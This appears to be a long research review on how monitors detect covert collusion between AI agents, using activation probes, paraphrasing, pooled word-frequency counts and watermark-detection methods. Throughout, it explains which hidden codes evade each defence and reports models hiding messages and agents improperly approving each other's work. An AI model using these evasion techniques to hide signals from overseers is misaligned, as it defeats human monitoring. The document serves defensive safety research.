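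Mohsin and Rahman checked this by adding agents that received the same instruction to collude, plus a sentence saying that they had decided against it. A probe trained by the NARCBench method did not separate colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46). Their own probe, which had refusers among its innocent training examples, separated them with an AUROC of 1.00. This fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and kept only the agents' public replies.

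Removing text also makes the probe's inputs unlike any it was trained on, which could explain part of the drop. In three repetitions with other models or a code-review task, the AUROC stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. The instruction thus seems to account for most but not all of the signal.

The timing of a test can also inflate its results. A monitor that scores a committee after the vote can look for votes for the colluders' option. In Mohsin and Rahman's data, this rule had an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations. Before the vote, the rule detected nothing, and the original NARCBench probe caught 7% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

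Mohsin and Rahman looked for the decision itself by giving agents identical instructions and letting each one choose whether to join. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98, and colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the instruction was removed. The probe was weaker as a monitor, and even its best version caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-positive rate.

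They also fine-tuned copies of the model on colluders' replies, so that the agents pursued the colluders' goal although no prompt mentioned it. The probe that had relied mostly on instructions separated these agents from honestly trained copies with an AUROC of 0.995. At its original threshold, however, it also flagged 21% of the groups with honestly trained copies, so an operator would have to reset the threshold with honest data from the new setting. The result is still encouraging, because nobody could find a goal learned in training by reading the prompts.

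It is less clear how well probes would detect collusion that arises without instructions or special training. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on agents that had to check each other's work but, because of a software fault, could not see enough of it to do so properly. At least one agent approved work improperly in 229 of 480 rounds, and an agent openly stated the reason in only two of those. The best of the five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were close to chance. Some of these approvals may have been bad judgement rather than collusion, which would make any detector look worse.

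Knowing about the monitor also helps agents avoid it. When Mohsin and Rahman warned all agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87% to 71%. When they also told the colluders to evade the monitor, the share fell to 55%. A general drop in scores caused most of the loss, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it.

### Access to the models and pooling their scores

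Probes need the activations of every agent they cover. Organisations that run open-weight models on their own computers have these, as do developers testing their own systems. A company that rents a closed model through an online service usually doesn't have them, although the provider could run the probes itself. When agents from different companies negotiate, perhaps nobody can see the activations of both sides.

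An operator with access to the activations could pool probe scores over many transcripts, as it would a text detector's scores. Pooling would strengthen a faint sign of collusion, but also any consistent error. The NARCBench method barely separated colluders from agents with private instructions to coordinate for honest reasons (AUROC 0.60). Many legitimate agents have confidential instructions, such as a purchasing agent that must not reveal its budget. If such an agent's scores were a tenth of a standard deviation too high, a pooled test would reach a z-score of about 3.2 after 1,000 transcripts and flag the honest agent.

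## Rewriting messages to remove or reveal a code

An operator can break a hidden code without finding it by sending every message through a paraphraser, a language model that rewrites the message in different words, and delivering only the new version. The operator doesn't need a baseline of innocent messages or any idea of which words carry the signal.

Rewriting can break even codes that no statistical test can detect. Suppose A encrypts each one-bit order with a one-time pad and writes the result as "steady" or "stable". If a paraphraser picks one of the two words at random, the word B receives is independent of A's choice. Even if the paraphraser keeps A's word a fifth of the time and picks at random otherwise, B reads only 60% of the orders correctly, and each word carries about 0.03 bits instead of one.

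Paraphrasing does not remove a meaning channel, because a paraphraser could do that only by changing what A says, and then it would no longer be delivering A's message.

### Three bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured how much hidden information remains in a text after it is paraphrased. The paper is about a model that hides steps of its own reasoning, but the method also applies to messages between instances. An encoder answered a question while hiding a random string of bits in the answer. A paraphraser rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the bits.

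Two of their six schemes came from watermarking, which marks text as machine-written by making some tokens slightly more likely than others. In the other four, the prompt told the encoder to open with one of 16 introductions (four bits), state an age between 0 and 63 (six bits), work in a made-up acronym or name (30 bits), or devise its own scheme (30 bits).

GPT-3.5 paraphrased the answers, which in most cases came from the stronger GPT-4. Roger and Greenblatt chose a weaker model because a paraphraser as capable as the sender might recognise the code and preserve it. In one version, GPT-3.5 kept the meaning of the whole answer. In the other, it was also given the question and kept only what was relevant to it.

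After paraphrasing, almost every scheme carried less than two bits per answer, or about three bits per kilobyte (roughly 1,000 characters). A 200-token message is slightly shorter than a kilobyte, so paraphrasing would cut what it can carry from the 50 bits estimated earlier to fewer than three.

This is an average, and a long message may occasionally get through whole. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each detect a 30-bit acronym 90% of the time, independently. The paraphraser then misses the acronym and the decoder reads it in 9% of cases, so an average of 2.7 bits per answer gets through. Roger and Greenblatt tried to prevent this by penalising answers that another model rated as suspicious. An encoder that checked its answers for suspiciousness in advance avoided the penalty and still got an average of two bits through.

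### When a few bits are enough

Roger and Greenblatt concluded that hidden reasoning would be mostly useless at three bits per kilobyte. That is plausible for a long calculation, but collusion may need far less information.

One of their experiments shows how useful a few bits can be. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to agree with users' political views, which it had to infer from a birth year and an opinion about a past president. When the model answered directly, it matched the user's views 54% of the time. When it first wrote one of 18 stock introductions, each standing for an election year, it matched them 80% of the time, even though choosing among 18 introductions conveys only 4.2 bits. Introductions chosen at random did not help.

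An order to either hold or lower a price takes one bit. At three bits per kilobyte, a 25-character remark such as "Steady demand again today" can carry 0.075 bits, which would let B read about 66% of A's orders correctly. But if A repeats an order in 25 messages and B follows the majority, B will be right about 95% of the time. The receiver can pool weak evidence, just as a monitor can. Paraphrasing would therefore disrupt orders that change every hour more than messages about a lasting fact, such as whether a customer is likely to default on a loan, because A can keep repeating the fact.

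If the code is fixed, repetition also gives the monitor more to count. An operator that paraphrases messages should therefore keep the originals, since paraphrasing may remove the evidence.

### Codes that survive paraphrasing

Later work has found codes that paraphrasing does not remove, including some that emerged in training. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) describes a scheme that hides bits in high-level patterns of reasoning instead of in words. For example, a model might start with a worked example to signal 0 and with a general rule to signal 1. The scheme withstood paraphrasing across several models and kinds of problem, and the reasoning mostly led to the same answers as before.

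Anwar and colleagues compared six codes in a version of their loan task. They trained a model to signal the applicant's nationality in its summary. Before the summaries were paraphrased, the model decided every case correctly with each code.

They then tried two paraphrasers. The mild one used instructions adapted from Anthropic's test for hidden reasoning. The aggressive one had instructions to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure while preserving the meaning.

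| How the summary signals nationality | Correct decisions after mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Headings in capitals or lower case | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or dashed lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive voice | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary or invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

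The last two codes, which are meaning channels, survived almost intact. More surprisingly, the mild paraphraser removed only one of the four simple wording and format codes. The 38% for "employment" and "job" is well below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the aggressive paraphraser partly reversed the code instead of erasing it. A receiver that learned to swap the meanings of the two words would be right 62% of the time.

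Anwar and colleagues planted these codes by training models on explicit examples. Codes that develop on their own may be less consistent and easier to damage. The results therefore show that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against a code that agents devised themselves.

### Training one model on the originals and another on paraphrases

A monitor can also use paraphrasing as a pooled test, by checking across thousands of texts whether the original wording was useful for anything. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (Roger, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this for reasoning traces, the working a model writes before its answer.

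Roger had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct traces that an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for mathematical problems. One copy of the base model learned to imitate the original traces, and another learned to imitate the paraphrases. Both copies then attempted problems from MATH, a standard benchmark. If the early Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hidden useful steps in its wording, the copy trained on paraphrases should do worse.

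The difference was only about 1.4 percentage points, whereas removing the reasoning altogether lowered performance by more than 50 points. Roger also trained a weaker base model to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. It performed poorly, so reasoning does not help merely by giving the model more tokens to compute with.

*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* (2026) reports that Anthropic used the same test on Claude Opus 4.6, again without a loss of performance. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports a test on 9,000 mathematical transcripts, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the paraphraser. *Section 4b*, a summary of that card, reports that both copies were 86.4% to 86.6% accurate, compared with 16.3% for a copy trained on empty traces. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses in its mathematical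 reasoning.

Because the test was resource-intensive, Anthropic ran it on traces from an earlier version of Mythos Preview that had completed most of its reinforcement learning. The contents pages of Anthropic's *System Cards* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) list no section on the test. The June card describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. The good result for Mythos Preview may therefore not hold for its successors.

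### What a small difference can rule out

Anwar and colleagues argue that both possible results of this test are ambiguous. If the two copies do equally well, there may have been no code, or the code may have survived paraphrasing and reached both. The copies may also have failed to learn a code the original model used because they had too few examples. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, paraphrasing may have removed a code, removed legitimate reasoning, or produced a style that is harder to imitate.

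In a discussion below the post, Roger answers the first objection with an upper limit. Roger would be surprised if paraphrasing had broken less than a fifth of any link between wording and reasoning. If it broke at least a fifth, hidden reasoning could account for at most five times the measured difference, or about 7 percentage points. A 5-point difference in a future model would be much more worrying, because the limit would then be 25 points.

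The limit is uncertain. With about 1,500 answers per model, chance could shift the difference by two or three points, which would raise the limit to around 20. The assumed fifth is also uncertain. In Anwar and colleagues' experiment, mild paraphrasing left accuracy at 100% for the heading code and lowered it only 8% of the way from 100% to chance for the list code. But their instructions were adapted for loan summaries, so these figures may not apply to mathematical reasoning.

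Roger had already taken some precautions against the other problems. The paraphraser used common formatting that a base model should imitate easily, and Roger discarded pairs of traces whose lengths differed by more than 25%. An operator could also compare the copy trained on the originals with the model that wrote them. If the copy did much worse, one possible reason would be that it had failed to learn a code.

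Roger accepts that paraphrasing would not remove codes in the meaning of the text, but guesses that current models use this kind of hidden reasoning as little as the kind that paraphrasing would remove. The test provides no evidence for that guess.

A more basic problem in detecting collusion is that the test finds only codes that help with the task. A hidden order to hold a price would not improve a mathematics score, so the test would miss it. An operator could adapt the method by training one copy of a model to predict B's prices from A's original messages and another to predict them from paraphrases. If A used the first-letter code, the first copy could learn from thousands of hours that S usually precedes a steady price, without being told to look at first letters, but it would learn nothing if A encrypted the letters with a one-time pad.

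### Training a paraphraser to expose the code

A paraphraser can also make a hidden message readable to everyone. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to do this with the four-codeword version of their coin-flip reasoning. The training rewarded paraphrases that reduced the steganographic gap between receiver and outsider, and penalised any that changed the receiver's answer. The paraphraser therefore could not succeed by deleting the code and had to make the information available to the outsider. It nearly eliminated the gap, while a paraphraser trained only to preserve answers did not.

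This approach suits an operator that wants to know what its agents are telling each other. But training requires a task with known answers and a receiver that already understands the code, so the operator must suspect a particular agent before it can begin.

Paraphrasing can also correct a misleading gap between the receiver's accuracy and the outsider's. The receiver was 27 to 52 percentage points more accurate on all six loan codes, including the two carried in the meaning of the text. For the heading code, part of the gap arose because the outsider was unused to the style of the summaries. When the outsider first rewrote them in its own style, its accuracy rose from 48% to 65%, close to the roughly 70% possible without knowing the applicant's nationality.

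### The cost to honest work

In Roger and Greenblatt's tests, paraphrasing barely affected the quality of mathematical explanations but reduced performance on general instructions by 8%. At October 2023 prices, using GPT-3.5 to paraphrase GPT-4 added only about 5% to the cost, but answers took 50% longer to produce. Agents that exchange many short messages would face that delay at every step.

Errors can be more serious than delays. Anwar and colleagues found that aggressive paraphrasing damaged the content of 16% of sampled loan summaries, compared with about 3% for mild paraphrasing. One summary changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of $18,742, and another changed 12 years to "a decade and a half". If a loan case passed through five agents with a 16% risk of damage at each handover, and the errors were independent, 58% of cases would contain at least one error. The mild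 paraphraser would reduce this to about 14%, but it left most of the codes in place.

Some text cannot be reworded freely. Changing a file name can break a program, and changing a contract clause can alter an obligation. Roger and Greenblatt give the example of two successive function calls, whose order could encode a bit. A paraphraser can safely swap them only if it understands the program well enough to know that the order does not matter. It might also suspect that a large prime number in cryptographic code carries a message but be unable to generate a suitable replacement.

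Roger and Greenblatt suggest limiting such choices before paraphrasing. An operator could require primes from a common cryptographic library, standard examples in explanations, and coding rules that leave fewer optional decisions. For agents that trade or process claims, it could replace free text with fixed fields wherever possible and paraphrase only the remaining prose. The sellers could then report demand as "up", "down" or "unchanged" instead of writing a sentence. This would remove the first-letter code, but A could still signal B by choosing a false value.

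## How context-dependent codes affect pooled counts

Pooled counts can reveal a fixed code because it shifts word frequencies in the same direction in every transcript. A context-dependent code may favour "steady" in one message and "stable" in the next, so the two shifts cancel in the total. Whether pooling can still detect such a code depends on how often the same context recurs and on whether the payload contains more of one value than the other.

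### What a shifting code costs the monitor

Suppose seller A uses every choice between "steady" and "stable" to send one bit, and 60% of the bits are 1s. An innocent seller writes each word half the time. If "steady" always means 1, A writes it 60% of the time. In 400 choices, a monitor would count about 240 uses of "steady", compared with the 200 expected from an innocent seller. The standard deviation for an innocent seller is 10, so z is about 4.

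Suppose there are 1,000 equally common contexts, such as 1,000 different words that can come before the choice. A and B share a secret list in which "steady" means one in half of the contexts and zero in the other half, with no visible pattern. A writes "steady" 60% of the time where it means one and 40% of the time where it means zero, so the word's overall share stays at 50% however many transcripts the monitor pools.

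The monitor can recover the signal by sorting the choices by context. It checks whether the two words match in every pair of choices that A made in the same context. An innocent seller's words match in 50% of pairs. A's words match in 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of pairs, whatever "steady" means in that context. In 10,000 such pairs, the expected number of matches is 5,200 for A and 5,000 for an innocent seller. The standard deviation is 50, so z is again 4.

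A log with n choices has about n²/2 pairs, and one pair in 1,000 shares a context. Getting 10,000 usable pairs therefore takes √(2 × 1,000 × 10,000), or about 4,500 choices, roughly 11 times as many as the fixed code required. The number of choices needed grows as the square root of the number of contexts.

| Equally common contexts | Choices needed for z = 4 | Average choices per context |
|---|---|---|
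| 1 (fixed code) | 400 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,400 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 4,500 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | 45,000 | 0.45 |
| 10 million | 450,000 | 0.045 |

In the last two rows, most contexts never repeat, and all the evidence comes from the few that do. If A sends a bit in one choice in five, finding the fixed code takes 10,000 choices, as in the earlier example, and finding a code with 1,000 contexts takes about 112,000.

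If no context repeats, there are no pairs to compare. The test also fails if A encrypts the payload so that ones and zeros are equally common, because the words then match in 0.5² + 0.5² = 50% of pairs, even when contexts repeat often. Encryption would hide a fixed code from these counts just as well, so changing the code's meaning with context only helps A when the payload is unbalanced.

The monitor must also work out what the code depends on, which could be the preceding word, the hour or the topic. At an overall false-positive rate of 1%, testing 1,000 candidate features takes only about one and a half times as much text as testing one, because z in this test grows in direct proportion to the number of choices. Sorting too finely moderately increases the amount of text needed. If the code depends on the hour but the monitor sorts by hour and weekday, it has seven times as many contexts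 and needs about 2.6 times as much text. Sorting too coarsely is worse because it mixes contexts in which the code has opposite meanings.

Innocent writers also choose words by context. If innocent sellers write "steady" 60% of the time after some words and 40% after others, pairs of their choices from the same context match 52% of the time without any code. The monitor therefore needs the innocent rate in each context as well as the overall rate.

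### Watermarks as a measured parallel

The closest measurements come from research on watermarks. Like a covert code, a watermark is a keyed signal in a model's writing, and it lets a provider with the secret key recognise its model's text. Several research groups have tested whether an outsider without the key can find the watermark. It should be easier to find than a covert message because its "payload" never changes, as if the sender in the example above sent only ones.

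*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known design. Before each token, the software hashes the preceding token into a number that looks random but is always the same for that token. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list", then raises the scores of all green tokens by a fixed amount. An increase of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token over a red one by about 7.4, so if the choice is between two equally likely words and only one is green, the green word now appears 88% of the time.

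Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. With lists of equal size, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. The watermarked texts of that length averaged 159.5. A threshold of z = 4, or about 128 green tokens, detected 98.4% of the watermarked texts, with a theoretical false-positive rate of 3 in 100,000.

Repetition can cause false positives for someone with the key. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human text that keeps repeating the name will look watermarked, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once. Someone without the key, however, needs those repetitions to notice that some words are unusually common after others.

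In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text*, Zhao, Ananth and colleagues (2023) proposed a simpler version called Unigram, which uses the same green list for every token. They proved that it withstands twice as many edits as the design with changing lists. However, an observer may learn the list more easily, because the same words are unusually common in every text. They suggest replacing the list occasionally, which would make the code depend on the date.

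*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) warns that lists based on a single preceding token are also learnable. An observer can find the words that follow a given token less often than expected. A wider context makes this harder. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one preceding token gives 50,000 possible contexts, and three give 125 trillion. If all contexts were equally common, the monitor in the two-word example would need about 32,000 choices with one preceding token and 1.6 billion with three. In real text, some phrases are much more common than others, so the monitor would get usable pairs from them much sooner.

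### Finding a watermark without the key

In *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) tested how easily an outsider can detect a model's watermark. The outsider can send prompts and read the answers, but cannot see token probabilities or change the sampling settings. They designed one test for each of three families of watermark.

To test for green lists, Gloaguen and colleagues deliberately repeated contexts. Each prompt gave the model a sentence opening, such as "I bought", followed by a repeated digit, and asked it to complete the sentence with a random fruit from a list of four. They collected 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits, or 9,000 in total. They then flagged the combinations in which the model chose its preferred fruit unusually often or rarely.

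The green list depends on the digits just before the answer, so a watermark should favour or suppress the same fruit after the same digit, whatever the opening. A model's ordinary preferences should not follow the digits so consistently. For each digit, the test counts how many openings have flags in the same direction, then takes the difference between the highest and lowest counts. It randomly rearranges the 90 results 10,000 times to estimate how often chance produces a difference that large.

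The second family includes the watermark in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023). The software replaces its random numbers with a secret list, the key, and starts each answer at a random place in it. The model's word probabilities stay the same when averaged over all possible keys. But the same prompt and starting point always produce the same answer, so a list of 256 entries allows at most 256 different answers to a prompt. The test is to generate 1,000 continuations of "This is the story of", each 50 tokens long, and count how many are distinct. The count should be about 251 with a list of 256 entries, 791 with a list of 2,048, and 1,000 without a watermark.

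The third family keeps a record, or cache, of contexts it has already used. When a context comes up again, the software samples normally. This avoids repeated distortions, but it lets an outsider compare the model's behaviour with and without the watermark. In the test, the model copies out an unusual string of characters and then chooses between two fruits. The tester collects 75 answers with that string already in the cache and 75 with the cache cleared, then compares how often the model chose each fruit.

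Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table gives the results at a 1% significance level, at which chance should cause a false alarm in about 1% of runs.

| Watermark family | Answers collected | Watermarks caught | False alarms without a watermark | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green lists | 9,000 | 100% in 44 of 56 combinations of model and setting, 0–98% in the rest | 0–3% | $2.43 |
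| Secret list of random numbers | 1,000 | 100% | 0% | $0.28 |
| Cache | 150 | 12–100% | 0–2% | $0.10 |

The costs assume November 2024 prices for GPT-4o and 8,100 answers for the first test. That test never detected three of the eight settings on Qwen2-7B. For another model, Yi1.5-9B, the published results for three settings show no detections at the 5% level but 100% at the stricter 1% level, which is impossible. The median results for those settings support the 100% figure.

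The tests also worked on some designs they did not originally target. The green-list test detected a version that switched among three keys. It also detected SynthID-Text, the watermark Google DeepMind uses in its Gemini apps, in tests on the open model Gemma-7B. For SynthID-Text, the run of repeated digits had to be exactly as long as the watermark's context. For simpler green-list designs, finding the context length took an additional 5,000 queries.

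None of the tests found a watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models may not have had one, or they may have had a design that the tests do not cover. Gloaguen and colleagues offer no mathematical guarantee that the tests will detect every watermark, even within the three watermark families they cover.

Turning the watermark off in every second answer barely weakened most of the tests. When the software instead ignored the secret list for a random 5% of tokens, the second test could still detect a list of 256 entries but no longer detected one of 2,048. One stray token changes everything after it, so exact repetitions become rare. Occasional random word choices could likewise protect a colluding agent's code from tests that look for exact copies, but they would only weaken the evidence in a count.

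### Letting the model choose the context

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) developed Water-Probe, a single test for several watermark families, in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* The test asks the model two similar questions, such as two differently worded requests for a country with a large population, and makes it write some irrelevant text before answering. That text determines which part of the key the watermark uses. If changing the text shifts the answers to both questions in the same way, the model probably has a watermark. The similarity score for these shifts is close to 0 without a watermark and reaches 1 if the shifts are identical.

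In the first version, the prompt specifies the irrelevant text, such as "abcd". In the second, the model picks a random letter, number and animal, and its answers are grouped by what it picked. The second version is closer to sorting a log by context, because the tester doesn't control which context comes up.

| Watermark | Average similarity, prescribed text | Average similarity, text chosen by the model |
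|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Green lists from the preceding token | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Aaronson and Kirchner's scheme | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Secret list of random numbers (two variants) | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.42 and 0.73 |

These are averages over nine models, with 10,000 samples in each test. The first version gave stable results for green lists with only 1,000 samples, but the second needed at least 10,000 because it relies on the same opening appearing more than once. The second version was the only one that detected the secret lists, whose starting point doesn't depend on the text.

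Water-Probe is less suited to Unigram, because Unigram has only one green list and there is no second list to compare it with. Liu and colleagues can compare the model's answers with those expected from an ordinary model, but they point out that a difference may be the model's own habit. A monitor can find a fixed code in little text but needs an outside baseline to interpret it. Shifting codes take much more text to find, but the monitor can compare contexts within the same log, provided innocent word choices don't vary between contexts in the same way.

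Liu and colleagues also tried to hide a watermark better by choosing one of several keys at random for each answer. With eight keys, similarity in the second version fell from 0.34 to 0.16. When the model wrote five random words instead of three, it fell from 0.32 to 0.07, barely above the 0.06 for a model without a watermark. The watermark also became easier to remove. On text rewritten by GPT-3.5, the detector's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

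A watermark can switch at random among eight keys, and colluding agents could switch among eight conventions in the same way. The watermark's owner can try all eight keys and see which one gives an unusually high count of green tokens, because the signal is always the same. A receiver that doesn't know what message to expect can't identify the convention this way, so the sender would have to use part of its small payload to indicate it.

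### Recovering keys and rewording text

An outsider that knows the design may be able to recover the key. *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the key, a secret list, by solving an optimisation problem, and does so accurately from a few samples of watermarked text. The method still works if the text has shifted or contains errors. A monitor that correctly guessed the form of a covert code could try the same approach and, if it recovered the key, check every transcript directly.

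If the person counting has the key, and so knows what to count, pooling works even when each text carries almost no evidence. For example, *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* (2026) proposes a watermark too weak to reliably identify any single text but strong enough to estimate what share of a large collection came from the model.

Context dependence also constrains the sender, because the receiver needs the same context to read the code. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (Carmona, Irureta and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker that reads a watermark's published design and then chooses between two attacks. The attacker rewords text to erase watermarks that are hard to learn, and it learns and forges those that survive rewording. Every existing watermark in the paper's comparison failed against this attacker.

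This suggests that an operator should combine pooled counts with paraphrasing. A wording code with a wide context is hard to detect by counting, but changing the surrounding words easily breaks it. A fixed code may survive light rewording, but it shows up in the counts if its payload is unbalanced. Carmona and colleagues show that a code can strike a better compromise between these weaknesses. Their own watermark, KeyedLex, takes its key from the grammar of the previous sentence, which rewording changes little. It lost about half of its signal in their tests, while the best alternative lost two thirds. An agent's code could depend on something similarly stable, such as whether the previous sentence was a question, but there are few such contexts, so each would recur often.

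### Watermarks that no test can find

In Aaronson's design, which was the easiest for Water-Probe to identify, each text looks normal on its own. According to Christ, Gunn and Zamir's *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), its guarantee holds only while no two texts share a passage of a certain length. They set out to remove that condition. Under their definition, which applies Hopper and colleagues' game to watermarks, an outsider can send any prompts to the original model and to one that may have a watermark, basing each prompt on earlier answers, and still have only a negligible advantage over guessing.

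The method treats each token as a series of binary digits. The software first generates text with ordinary random numbers and adds up how much randomness went into it. For example, a digit that the model gave a probability of 1/4 adds two bits. Once the total passes a threshold, the text so far becomes a label for the rest of the answer. For each remaining digit, the software feeds the secret key, the label and the digit's position into a pseudorandom function, which returns a number between 0 and 1. The software writes a 1 if that number is at most the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise.

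The digits therefore keep their usual probabilities. A label with that much randomness almost never occurs twice, so the numbers almost never repeat either. Asking the same question thousands of times doesn't help the outsider, because most answers soon diverge and get different labels, while short or predictable answers never reach the threshold and stay unmarked.

The key holder tries each possible opening of a text as the label and computes the number u for every later digit. A 1 scores ln(1/u) and a 0 scores ln(1/(1 − u)). The average score is 1 in unrelated text and 1 + 0.69 × H in watermarked text, where H is the entropy of the digit in bits. The watermarked average reaches 1.69 where the model was equally likely to write either digit. The key holder can therefore detect the watermark if the text is long enough and has enough entropy.

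The guarantee assumes that the key stays secret and that one-way functions exist, which Hopper and colleagues also assume for their hidden messages. The text must also be random enough. If the threshold were 128 bits, an assistant producing 0.26 bits per token would write about 490 tokens before the watermark began, so most short messages between agents would carry no watermark. Christ and colleagues show that any undetectable watermark must leave predictable text unmarked.

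Gloaguen and colleagues consider the method impractical so far, mainly because it generates text slowly. They tried a simpler version, which applies Aaronson's watermark only when the preceding tokens were surprising enough. As they raised the required level of surprise, the watermark became harder to detect both with and without the key, but their own test, which doesn't use the key, weakened faster.

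Two colluding agents could use the same trick to avoid repeating a context, since the start of each message would determine which part of the key they use next. But an instance that only writes text could not run this scheme or the perfect codes. It would more likely use a simple rule based on something like the hour or the first letter of the partner's last message. Such rules create few contexts, so a monitor could count within each one.

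### Why logs are harder to test

Watermark tests succeed largely because the tester chooses the prompts and can repeat them thousands of times. A monitor reading logs has only the messages the agents sent. A context such as "I bought" followed by five sevens may never occur in those logs, and if a useful phrase occurs 20 times, the monitor cannot request 80 more examples. If the code depends on an agent's private notes, an outside monitor may not see the context at all.

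A watermark also affects every suitable token in every answer, because the sampling software applies it automatically. A colluding agent may signal only when it has something to report, and it may stay silent if it recognises a test. Its payload also varies, which makes its word choices less consistent. In the two-word example, a payload of only ones would give matching words in every repeated context, compared with 52% of pairs for the payload with 60% ones. The success rates for watermarks are therefore probably much higher than a monitor could expect for a covert code in the same amount of text.

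This is less of a problem when agents do routine work. If every message in a claims pipeline begins with one of the same few phrases, a monitor can group word choices by the phrase that precedes them, without sending any prompts. It could also check whether a phrase has the same effect on the next word across many otherwise different transcripts, which is the comparison behind the green-list test. If the agents wrote long, varied messages, the monitor would have fewer repeated phrases to work with.

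### Making contexts recur

An operator can add repetition to the agents' normal work, for example by making every seller answer one standard question about demand each hour, always after the same text. Within that single context, even a code that shifts with context has a fixed meaning. If A's payload is still 60% ones, about 400 answers give a z of 4, compared with the 4,500 ordinary choices needed with 1,000 contexts. This works only if A uses the standard answer to signal, which the operator could make more likely by asking the question just before B sets its price, when an order would be most useful.

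The planted text should look like ordinary work, because a strange prompt full of repeated digits would alert an agent that knows about such tests. The test also has to account for everything the code depends on. If the code's meaning changes with the hour as well as the preceding text, answers from different hours could still cancel out in the pooled counts, and the operator would need to group them by hour.

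An operator who can copy an agent's full prompt and history can rerun the same moment 100 times, then change one feature at a time, instead of waiting for contexts to repeat. If A writes "steady" in 95 of 100 reruns at two o'clock and in five of 100 at three o'clock, with everything else the same, the hour clearly affects the choice. Running a clean instance with the same public history can show whether this is normal behaviour.

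Reruns help against a one-time pad because A uses the same bit each time. Planted questions don't help, because A encrypts each live answer with a new bit.

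## What hidden signals language models have produced

Whether pooled counts can expose a hidden code depends on the kind of code. Experiments since 2024 give some idea of which kinds language models produce. In most of these experiments, researchers told a model to hide something, but in a few, a code appeared without anyone asking for it.

### The first capability tests

Motwani and colleagues ran the first systematic tests of hidden signalling between language models in 2024. Their threat model is a network of agents watched by a monitor, and they rank monitors by how much access they have. The weakest can only read the agents' messages. Stronger ones can also inspect each agent's state and rerun its model, or send messages of their own.

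The tests break hidden messaging into the skills it requires. Swapping words according to a codebook requires little more than agreement on the code. Schemes with security proofs require harder skills, such as encryption or estimating token probabilities. GPT-4 scored well above earlier models, and Motwani and colleagues found that the ability to hide messages was growing faster than the ability of equally capable models to catch them. GPT-4 was still weak at hiding messages in absolute terms, and *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) puts its best rate of successful secret transmission at 26%.

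Zolkowski and colleagues tested newer models in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (2025). According to Karpov, the models could pass a hidden message when a prompt told them to, but a toy maze task gave evidence that they could not hide a whole chain of reasoning.

### Codes that models wrote on request

Karpov then tested 34 models. Each had to answer an everyday question, such as whether to drink coffee before or after breakfast, while the first letters of its sentences spelled out a sequence of digits. Ten letters stood for the ten digits, so one sentence could carry up to 3.3 bits. Claude Opus 4.5 hid sequences of eight single digits without a mistake. Sequences that included two- and three-digit numbers were harder. Across all sequences, it got 92% of the numbers right when it had to hide four digits, but only 12% when it had to hide 50.

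The monitor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read one answer at a time with its question. It flagged about 1% of the answers in which Opus 4.5 had hidden single digits.

Simply counting how many sentences start with one of the code's ten letters should do much better. In Karpov's set-up, the pairing of letters and digits could change with every answer, so S might mean 3 in one answer and 7 in the next, but the ten letters stayed the same. Karpov estimates that they begin 55–60% of English words, but they begin every sentence that correctly encodes a digit. If 57.5% of innocent sentences start with one of them, all eight sentences of an innocent answer will do so about 1.2% of the time. Ten such answers in a row would occur by chance less than once in a billion billion tries. A monitor that didn't know which letters to watch would need somewhat more text.

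Models did far worse when they had to work out the hidden content while writing. Karpov gave five models problems that they could solve by reasoning openly but usually not by answering immediately. The test counted a success only if the model solved the problem, evaded the monitor and could not have solved it by simpler means. Success rates were at most 11% in each of 18 combinations of model and problem type, and mostly zero. Printing 400 full stops before answering worked at least as well as hidden reasoning. These results are reassuring for anyone who reads a model's reasoning, but they are less informative about collusion, because an instance that passes on a fact it already knows only has to encode it.

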